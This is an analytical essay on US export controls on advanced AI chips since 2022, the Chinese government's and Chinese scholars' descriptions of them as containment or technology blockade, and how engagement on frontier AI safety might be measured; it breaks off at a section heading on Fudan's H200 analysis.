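# How China sees US chip controls, and whether they reduced its engagement on AI safety

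## The chip controls, China's terms for them, and the forms of AI safety engagement

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. US officials cite national security, while Chinese officials call the policy containment, an attempt to hold back China's development as a whole. Most of the world's leading AI developers are in these two countries, so an international effort against the gravest dangers of AI would need both. Critics of the controls argue that they have made China less willing to join such an effort. Defenders respond that China's willingness depends mostly on other things, and some think the controls help.

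### How the United States controls AI chips

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, as the model processes huge amounts of text, images or code. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can run in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw video-game images, suit this work because each performs thousands of calculations at once, and developers connect thousands of them together. AI developers call the resulting computing power compute. It depends on how fast each chip calculates, fetches data from memory and exchanges data with other chips. A developer with weaker chips can often compensate by using more of them, more electricity and better engineering, so chip restrictions mostly make a given model slower and more expensive to build.

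Washington has leverage because so few companies make up the supply chain. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. US software and equipment are used at nearly every stage.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Its powers cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. An exporter must apply for a licence to ship a controlled item, and the chance of getting one depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from a refusal, which some lawyers describe as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor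 Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, the applicant has a real chance of approval. Some of the biggest policy changes since 2022 have moved a chip from one review policy to the other.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on performance thresholds. Since 2023, the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 rules require a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some weaker chips with high performance relative to their area.

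The first thresholds, in 2022, covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. To avoid the controls, Nvidia soon cut the link speed to 400 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model. BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023. Nvidia then released the H20, which had far less computing power but fast memory, making it good at running trained models.

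The foreign direct product rule also applies US export law to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment, even if they never enter the United States. BIS applied this rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2020, so that a Taiwanese factory using American tools needed American permission to make Huawei's chips. BIS later extended the rule to advanced computing and then to chipmaking equipment. The US government also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls closer to its own.

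Thresholds restrict a product whoever the Chinese buyer is, while the Entity List restricts sales to particular organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decide which organisations to add or remove. A listed organisation may request removal in writing. US companies can still deal with it, but they need a licence for the goods specified in its entry, and the most common review policy is a presumption of denial.

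In practice, the list has blocked less trade than its reputation suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, between November 2020 and April 2021. A listing also does not automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending listings to companies that listed organisations own by half or more, but in November it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

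### The US measures from 2018 to 2026

BIS usually releases a rule some days before it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The table gives the release date for the rules of 2022 to 2024 and November 2026.

| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2018 | Denial order against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company | Barred US firms from supplying ZTE for seven years over breaches of an earlier sanctions settlement. Commerce lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its leadership. |
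| May 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List | Required licences for US exports to Huawei. |
| May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US technology. |
| 7 October 2022 | First countrywide chip controls | Restricted advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. Extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing and supercomputers. |
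| 17 October 2023 | First major revision | Caught the A800 and H800. Required licences for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China and widened the equipment controls. |
| 2 December 2024 | Memory and equipment controls | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, for all of China. Applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. |
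| January–May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Sorted the world into three tiers, with limits on compute for most countries and a presumption of denial for China. Also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. BIS announced its withdrawal in May and never enforced it. |
| April–August 2025 | H20 restriction and reversal | Required a licence for the H20 from April. The administration reversed course in July, and in August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. |
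| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. A separate 25% import tariff gave the government its share. |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Required licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. |

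The H200 rule relaxed the controls less than its headline suggested. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the number its maker has shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and the exporter must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Chinese companies seeking the same chips for sites abroad still faced a presumption of denial. The legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance issued in May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate.

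Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips could instead rent time on them in Malaysian data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes companies doing so through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies across linked sites as well as to single buildings, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump was due to meet Xi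 Jinping, China's leader, in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Washington's stated reasons mix military and economic aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the current security case, which is that rented compute could train models that help design weapons of mass destruction, run cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies on the ground that they pose no comparable threat. Another long-standing worry is "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. But the Congressional Research Service also lists, among the aims since 2018, preserving the US lead in chips and AI and slowing China's progress towards a self-sufficient chip industry. American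 officials can fairly cite the exemptions as evidence that the controls are narrow, but these wider aims also give Chinese officials grounds to disagree.

Revenue-sharing and trade deals have also made the security case for the controls less clear. Some former US officials objected in 2025 that selling licences for a share of revenue, or easing controls in return for trade concessions, broke with the past US practice of not bargaining over export controls. In July 2025, for instance, BIS dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US firms.

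The US has thus both tightened and loosened the controls, which helps in measuring their effect on diplomacy. If the controls reduce Chinese engagement on AI safety, engagement should recover somewhat after they are loosened. The test is messy, though, because the trade talks that led to a looser rule may also have improved relations generally.

### The Chinese vocabulary

Chinese officials and newspapers have standard terms for these measures. The most serious is *ezhi* (遏制, "containment"), the accusation that the United States wants to stop China's development altogether and is using military concerns as a cover. The usual term for export controls and related limits is *jishu fengsuo* (技术封锁, "technology blockade"). A speaker can complain of a blockade without alleging containment, so the choice of term gives some indication of how serious the complaint is.

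*Xiaoyuan gaoqiang* (小院高墙) translates "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Chinese writers often quote it and treat it as a pretence. The Entity List is *shiti qingdan* (实体清单), a term used in the headline of the Chinese business magazine Caixin's report on the suspended ownership rule, *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025).

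Two further terms describe China's own position. *Qia bozi* (卡脖子), literally "to seize by the neck", refers to stranglehold technologies, which are foreign-controlled inputs whose loss would halt an industry. The phrase became common in 2018, when the ban on ZTE stopped much of the company's business within weeks. *Zili ziqiang* (自立自强), or self-reliance, is the remedy, a policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic alternatives in strategic sectors. The policy is older than the chip controls. In 2014, China adopted a national plan to build a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030.

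The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may be about models that escape human control, or about data leaks, politically unwelcome content or dependence on foreign chips. The word alone is therefore not evidence of interest in the dangers that Western researchers usually mean by AI safety.

### What counts as engagement on AI safety

Frontier risks are severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over the models. AI safety engagement means talks, agreements, joint research or public commitments that address these risks, so a conference on AI and economic development does not count.

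Diplomats classify contacts between countries by who takes part. Track I is government to government. Track 1.5 mixes officials, often in a private capacity, with outside experts, and Track II involves only private experts. Only Track I can commit a state. The unofficial tracks let scientists and former officials test ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse, and can continue when official talks stop. An active Track II is therefore weak evidence of a government's willingness to negotiate. In China, though, experts often need official approval to take part, so their participation does suggest that the government tolerates the contact.

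"Willingness to engage" is a state of mind, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe it directly. Four kinds of conduct are observable, and each asks more of a participant than the one before:

1. Attending. China sends someone to the meeting, or a company joins the forum. The seniority and expertise of the people sent matter too.
2. Discussing frontier risk. The participants talk about severe harms from advanced models and do not spend the session on chip controls, development aid or general principles. Agendas, official summaries and participants' accounts are the usual evidence.
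3. Agreeing to something specific. The parties accept an undertaking definite enough that someone could later say whether they kept it, such as a test, a channel for reporting accidents or a limit on a particular use. A joint statement that AI should be "safe and beneficial" falls short.
4. Carrying it out. The tests take place, or the channel opens and people use it.

Attendance is the easiest of the four to count, but it is the weakest evidence because a government may send a delegation for prestige or to complain about the chip controls. Carrying out an agreement is the strongest evidence, though it is also the hardest to check. Presidents Biden and Xi reached the third step in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot verify whether the two countries are carrying out that agreement.

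The scale records only what happened, so the reasons need separate evidence. Either Washington or Beijing may be responsible for a cancelled meeting. The steps also don't always come in order. A Chinese company may test its models for dangerous abilities without any international agreement, because a domestic regulator or its own engineers want it to. Governments, companies and scientists also need separate scores, because Chinese scientists can sign a detailed statement on frontier risk in the same month that their government declines to discuss it.

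## The official Chinese view: the controls are containment

Chinese ministries protested against the US chip rules of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026 in much the same terms, saying that Washington uses national security as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Xi Jinping and his senior diplomats make the broader accusation that the US is trying to contain China through military alliances and trade as well as chip controls. US documents largely support the ministries' complaint but provide much less support for the accusation of containment.

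### From "sci-tech hegemony" to "economic coercion"

BIS released the first countrywide controls on 7 October 2022. The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of using them to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" and to protect its "sci-tech hegemony", according to AP's *China lashes out at latest US export controls on chips*. The Chinese word translated as "block" is *fengsuo*, as in "technology blockade". Mao used the same word to predict that the Americans would end up blockading themselves, in the translation Jeong uses in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*.

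On Monday the commerce ministry added that the rule would hurt American exporters too and threaten global supply chains. But it welcomed the removal of nine Chinese organisations from the US Unverified List, which names buyers that American officials have been unable to check, and cited this as proof that cooperation could work (Liu 2022, *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*).

On 14 October, Mao accused the United States of "abuse of export control measures" and "overstretching of the national security concept", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022). Later protests repeat this wording with small changes.

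China's public reaction was quiet for such a large measure. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* found no coordinated propaganda campaign. It attributed this partly to the Communist Party's five-yearly congress, which was about to open, when nobody in China had an interest in publicizing a setback to one of the Party's main goals. The strength of China's public protest is therefore a poor guide to how much a rule hurts it.

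Xi made the containment charge publicly on 6 March 2023, when he told political advisers from the private sector that "Western countries led by the United States" had subjected China to "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" (in the English wording of the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK). Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, called it unusual for Xi to name the United States, since he normally complains about "certain" countries. According to China's summary of his November 2022 meeting with President Biden, Xi had already warned that "suppression and containment" would only strengthen Chinese resolve.

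The speech shows how Xi saw American policy as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how the chip controls affected that view. News reports mentioned the chip sanctions alongside the speech, and they were certainly part of the background. But Xi was describing the five years since the 2017 Party congress, and the countrywide controls had existed for only the last five months of that period. He never mentions chips in the long readout published by the state broadcaster, CCTV, *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023). He also had a domestic reason to blame foreigners, since his listeners, as Wong and colleagues point out, belonged to a business community shaken by lockdowns and regulatory crackdowns.

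Qin Gang, then foreign minister, took the charge further the next day. When an NBC reporter asked whether a healthy relationship was still possible, Qin replied that Washington's "competition" really meant "to contain and suppress China in all respects". He compared the United States to a runner who tries to trip a rival instead of running faster. He also said that American "guardrails", meaning understandings that keep the rivalry from turning into conflict, amounted to a demand that China not respond when attacked (Qin, 2023, *秦刚外长记者会全文在这里*, bilingual transcript). Qin was talking about the relationship in general, but talks on AI risk are guardrails in this sense, so an official who accepts his argument has a reason to distrust them whatever is on the agenda.

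Later statements on chips were drier. In October 2023 the commerce ministry complained of "unilateral bullying" and promised "necessary measures" (Global Times, *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls*). The same day, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's principles for governing AI. In December 2024 the ministry called the new memory and equipment rules "typical economic coercion" (iChongqing, *China Firmly Opposes U.S. Semiconductor Export Control Measures*, 2024).

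The foreign ministry used that phrase again on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the remote access rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying American law in other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

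Neither ministry used the word *ezhi* (containment) in the Chinese text of its November 2026 statement. In Yicai's *外交部：美国横加干涉中国同其他国家开展正常贸易与科技合作* (2026), Guo accuses Washington of suppressing (*daya*, 打压) China's high-tech industries. Mao's best-known phrases of October 2022 were also about blocking, suppressing and hobbling Chinese companies, so the wording doesn't show a softening. Chinese spokespeople seem to prefer the narrower accusation in routine protests over chips, while leaders speak of containment when they describe American policy as a whole.

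### The argument and the American reply

Chinese spokespeople assert that the security case is a pretext more often than they argue for it. Their statements, read alongside the American record, suggest an argument along these lines:

1. The rules cover all of China and not only its armed forces.
2. American officials have said that they want the largest possible lead in advanced chips.
3. The restrictions have kept growing.
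4. Therefore the aim is to hold back China's development, and military use is an excuse.

The claim about coverage is largely correct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes licence requirements for supercomputers and advanced chip factories anywhere in China, whether or not their customers are military. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge factories owned by multinationals case by case.

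Even that advantage shrank in August 2025, when the US Commerce Department took the Chinese plants of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix off a list of trusted buyers. China's Ministry of Commerce objected in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Revocation of Validated End-User Authorization* that Washington had turned export controls "into a tool".

BIS answered in 2022 that China uses these chips to design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Advanced chips are easy to redirect, and under military-civil fusion a rule limited to declared military buyers would be easy to evade. This is a reasonable defence of countrywide coverage, but it also means that the controls deliberately hit civilian companies to reach military ones.

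The controls were narrower in the technology they covered than in their geography. For factories making logic chips, the kind that process data, the 2022 thresholds covered the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything more advanced. China could still buy equipment to make many older kinds of chip, including those used in cars and household appliances. A government trying to stop all industrial development is unlikely to have allowed those sales.

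The evidence about American aims comes chiefly from a speech that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave three weeks before the first rule. He said Washington had previously used a sliding scale, trying to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (White House transcript, Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He then praised the controls on Russia for showing that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent technology transfers.

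This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the Chinese case, because Sullivan made the lead a goal in itself. If the only aim were to keep particular weapons out of Chinese hands, the size of the lead would matter only where it affected those weapons. He was also not merely urging Americans to innovate faster, since he said this in the part of the speech about protecting American technology.

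He did limit the policy to a "select few technologies", calling leadership in them a national security imperative, and he spent most of the speech on research funding, skilled immigrants and alliances. American officials can argue that security requires a broad lead when AI may decide future wars. But this argument stretches "security" to cover general technological superiority, which is more or less what Chinese spokespeople mean when they accuse the US of overstretching the concept.

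On 13 October 2022, AFP asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Washington's stated priority of keeping "an enduring competitive edge" over China. She criticised the "Cold War zero-sum mentality" and major-power competition (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022*, 2022). In an opinion article for CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, Lamb (2022) placed Sullivan's words alongside the new US National Security Strategy.

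The controls widened fairly steadily until spring 2025, but not always for the same reason. When BIS extended them to Nvidia's A800 in 2023, and when it turned to rented computing power in 2026, it was mostly closing new routes to a capability it had already restricted. American officials can fairly call that enforcement. The December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory are harder to defend as enforcement, because that memory also goes into AI chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Together with the equipment rules, these limits restrict what China can make as well as what it can buy.

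Washington then reversed part of its policy, most notably by opening a route for H200 sales. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) observed that China was still pushing towards domestic production.

In May 2026 President Trump said that China had not approved H200 purchases because "they want to develop their own", according to a summit analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Trump had an obvious interest in presenting his policy as generous, and the sales came with a cap and other conditions. Still, it is hard to call a chip blockaded while the buyer's government is declining it. The claim that the restrictions only ever grow was accurate for the first two and a half years, but it is wrong for the period as a whole.

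The record supports the claim that the United States has tried to keep China behind in advanced chips and AI, for civilian as well as military users. Even if every premise of the containment argument were true, it would not quite follow that the United States is trying to stop China's development as a whole. Continued trade in older chips and the licensing of H200s are hard to reconcile with that aim.

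But a Chinese official could reasonably reply that Sullivan himself described computing technologies as "new sources of economic growth" and as drivers of progress in almost every scientific field. A country that wants the largest possible lead in such technologies must expect to slow its rival's economy, whether or not that is the purpose. Much of the disagreement is about whether foreseen economic harm counts as an aim. That distinction will reassure officials in Beijing less as more of the economy comes to depend on AI.

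In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced export controls on rare earths and defended them by citing the materials' military uses (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*). Beijing therefore accepts that a government may restrict goods with civilian uses for security reasons. Its objection to the US chip controls has to be about whether Washington's security reasons are sincere and its restrictions proportionate.

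### What Chinese and foreign readers are told

The domestic and foreign versions differed most for Xi's March 2023 speech. Chinese readers got the full accusation of containment, but Wong and colleagues noted that the English version from Xinhua, the state news agency, mentioned neither containment nor the United States.

The English text is much shorter than the Chinese readout, but length alone doesn't explain the omission. The English editors kept a figure for average annual growth of 5.2%, which comes shortly after the containment sentence in the Chinese version. They removed the accusation against the West and an admission that China had faced repeated Covid outbreaks and growing economic pressure at home, so foreign readers saw a more confident and less hostile Xi.

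The English-language state newspaper China Daily did print a milder version of the accusation. *Xi reaffirms support for private sector* (Xu, 2023) reported that Western countries had "tried to contain and suppress China". It left out "encirclement" and "all-round", and "tried to" made the campaign sound less successful.

The official English translation also softened Qin's remarks, though less. In Chinese, the unfair runner in his analogy even wants to send the rival to the Paralympics, while in the English the runner tries to "trip or even injure the other". Qin also spoke of a fight to the death, which the English translates as a "zero-sum game".

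As early as 10 October 2022, China Daily (2022), citing officials and experts, described the new chip rule to foreign readers as part of a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". It emphasised the harm to multinational companies, the part of the story most likely to win over a foreign reader.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, instead played down the controls. In comments that ChinaTalk translated, he wrote that the containment measures "aren't that big of a deal" and that the best response was to concentrate on development. His reassurance is similar to later Chinese claims of triumph over the controls. One commentator is weak evidence that China had a separate message for its domestic audience, but his emphasis is consistent with a leadership that did not want to dwell on a setback.

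By November 2026 the ministries' Chinese and English texts matched closely. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) contains the same charges and the same conditional threat as the English text in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This is as expected, because ministry statements are addressed partly to Washington. Xi's speech was for a domestic audience, so his editors had more reason to adjust it for foreign readers.

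### "Strategic stability" in 2026

China's complaint that the US overstretches the concept of security and abuses export controls barely changed in four years, but the language around it did. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and Trump endorsed a "constructive China–US relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese readout presented this as a guide for "the next three years and beyond" (quoted in Hong 2026, *Xi-Trump summit*).

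The phrase replaces "strategic competition", an American term that Beijing disliked. Zhao Hai, a Chinese foreign policy scholar, saw the new phrase as a counter to that American idea, according to Caixin Global's *U.S.-China Summit Signals Shift From Pure Competition, Experts Say* (2026). Three years earlier, Qin had called this competition a cover for containment.

The two governments gave the new words different meanings. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine (Liu 2026, *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*). Chip controls received little attention, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were "not a major topic". So the agreement gave Beijing a favourable description of the relationship without settling the chip dispute.

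It also gave Chinese officials a new kind of complaint. In November the commerce ministry complained that the remote access rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. Accusing the United States of containment means calling it hostile by design, which leaves little to negotiate. By accusing it of breaking an understanding, the ministry implied that there was one worth keeping, and it asked Washington to return to consultation. The threat of countermeasures was firmer than the "necessary measures" of 2023, but conditional.

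The two presidents met in Shenzhen two days later as planned. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they held hands and hugged briefly, while the dispute over AI chips stayed unresolved. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

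Chinese leaders may have changed only their tone, speaking of stability while still believing that the US aims to contain China. Hass (2023), in *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"*, saw no sign that Beijing expected better relations. He thought it wanted to ease American pressure, including the technology restrictions, while it prepared for relations to get worse. Semafor similarly interpreted the stability language of 2026 as a way to buy time.

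AI risk was still on the agenda when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, three days after BIS released the new chip rule. Xi told Trump that the two countries should increase their contacts and coordination, guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language readout, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). He named no test, channel or limit that either government could later be held to.

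## What Chinese scholars and think tanks say about the controls

Most Chinese scholars who write about the chip controls share their government's view of American motives. They disagree more about how badly the controls hurt China and how it should respond. Several prominent scholars want AI safety talks to go ahead while the controls remain. Nearly all of these writers work at state universities or institutes, so their articles also show what the authorities allow them to publish.

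### The aim of the controls

In a report finished the month before the October 2022 rule, Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan University wrote that the United States wants to "lock up" China's rise. They also argued, in a translation published by ChinaTalk, that each restriction relieves Washington's anxiety about China for a while, and that officials impose another when the anxiety builds up again. If they are right, Washington will keep adding restrictions whether or not the old ones worked.

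A week after the rule came out, Wang Zhongmei of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a state think tank, said the United States aimed to curb China's key industries and to limit its economic standing in Asia while moving supply chains to US allies.

Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). *China Trends #24* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) identifies CICIR as the think tank of China's Ministry of State Security. Li's 2025 commentary for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, traces the US policy to an American reaction against globalisation after the financial crisis. She expects the pressure to continue whoever is president, and has warned Chinese readers not to "harbor any illusions".

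Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao of Nanjing University agree that Washington is trying to suppress Chinese high technology, but doubt that it can do so for long. In *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* (2025), they point to divisions among Americans, reluctant allies and a shrinking gap in national power. Their forecast gives China a reason to be patient, though waiting for relief would gain it little if Li is right.

Cai Cuihong, an expert on US technology policy at Fudan, focuses more on how American aims have changed. In *Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China* (Cai and Wang, 2025), she and a colleague describe a "tech-war" to preserve US hegemony. In an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, she divides that policy into three stages. The first Trump administration tried to keep technology from particular Chinese companies. The Biden administration targeted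 everything China needs to build frontier AI, from chip design to memory. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

Wang Ning, who works at a research institute under the commerce ministry, saw a similar shift in May 2025, from denying China technology to shrinking the market for Chinese chips.

Zhang Xin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave four reasons why Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025, as summarised by Duchâtel and colleagues: the military case against the chip was weak, Huawei had a better chip, Nvidia was losing money, and American companies already had far more powerful chips. In this account, officials weighed the trade-offs and changed their minds. That fits the 2025 reversal better than an argument Xiao Junpeng and Zhang Ting published in January 2025.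 They wrote that American chip companies had lobbied for the measures against Japan in the 1980s, but that the government was now overriding its companies' interests.

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argues that the United States wants to keep China at least two generations behind in chip manufacturing (Caixin's *China’s Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025)). Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, which would support a stronger charge than Wei's.

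Another objection is legal. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that commercial and dual-use chips and AI models fall outside the national security exception in world trade rules.

### How much the controls hurt

The frankest Chinese assessment came before the countrywide controls. On 30 January 2022, Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies posted a report by a team under Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States. It concluded that both countries would suffer if they cut their technological ties, but that China would probably lose more. China might become self-sufficient in some core technologies, the authors wrote, but was a long way from surpassing the United States across the board (South China Morning Post's *Top Chinese university pulls report*). They also found that only 10% of the Chinese who went to the United States to study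 AI came home, according to The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China’s tech deficiencies get deleted?*

The report disappeared within a week. The China Project says it lasted less than a day, but Asia Times dates the removal to Thursday, after media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had begun covering it on Tuesday. Normile (2022), in the journal Science, also says it lasted several days. According to a notice on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, the author had deleted the report. The institute gave no reason. Official pressure is the most likely explanation, though nobody has documented it. If Asia Times has the sequence right, the foreign coverage may have done more to prompt the removal than the findings themselves, which Chinese media had already shared.

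In early 2023, after reports that Japan and the Netherlands would join the American equipment controls, Wei's association warned in Chinese of "enormous harm" (巨大伤害) to China's semiconductor industry. Its English version used the milder phrase "serious harm", according to the parallel texts in ChinaTalk's *China’s Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls*. The association softened its warning for foreign readers even though it wanted governments to reconsider and so had an incentive to exaggerate.

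Shen and Mo expected real obstacles in the short term, but nothing like "the sky is falling", and thought the pressure would eventually strengthen Chinese industry. Wei's figures seem to support them. Between 2018 and 2024, revenue grew by 156% in Chinese chip design and 144% in chip manufacturing, and China now makes half the chips it uses, up from 13.5% in 2013. But these totals include chips for cars and washing machines, so they are weak evidence about AI. In the same article, Wei concedes that China's large AI models still depend heavily on American chips. In a speech on 25 November 2025, he called computing power the most critical bottleneck in AI (Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*).

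Cai is more sceptical than Shen and Mo about the benefits of pressure. In her August 2026 interview, she said pressure can push China to innovate but does not do so automatically. If Chinese companies and local governments respond by duplicating each other's factories or making poor substitutes, the gap could become entrenched. She called advanced chips China's "most conspicuous bottleneck" and said the problem includes high-bandwidth memory, packaging and software.

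But she said the controls had failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, citing Moonshot's Kimi K3. The two judgements are compatible, because a shortage can make catching up harder without preventing it.

Two weeks after the remote access rule, even Global Times, in an article for foreign readers, quoted the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang acknowledging that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" (Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). He said China still lacked the most advanced lithography machines, but could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available.

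### How China should respond

*Mind the Gap*, a study of Chinese journal articles on decoupling, found that scholars often recommended staying open to the world while becoming more self-reliant. The Peking University team similarly called for continued scientific exchange, more research spending and efforts to keep talented people in China.

Others want China to retaliate as well. Shen and Mo proposed using access to the Chinese market as leverage and, if necessary, as a "strategic weapon". By November 2025, Jin Canrong of Renmin University in Beijing thought China had learned to retaliate. In his view, it now had "its own cards to play", such as rare earths, and had discovered that Trump "bullies the weak and fears the strong".

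Scholars disagree more about whether to buy American chips when Washington allows it. In July 2025 Shen Yi compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation. Zhang Xin thought H20 imports might temporarily slow the switch to domestic chips but could no longer reverse it.

In September 2025 Wei urged China to stop relying on Nvidia's GPUs and design a new kind of processor for training language models, although Tom's Hardware noted that he offered no concrete design. Two months later he proposed combining older domestic chips with a design for computing inside memory, and said the result could match Nvidia's much more advanced chips. But in January 2026, when H200 sales were expected, he told Global Times that imports could ease short-term demand without weakening China's resolve to innovate, according to LongPort.

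The consultancy Trivium China's *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026) took this as an endorsement and described Wei as highly influential with policymakers. His position is coherent if imports are a stopgap, but companies with enough Nvidia chips may have less reason to buy the domestic chips he wants them to improve.

### Fudan's analysis of the H200 licences

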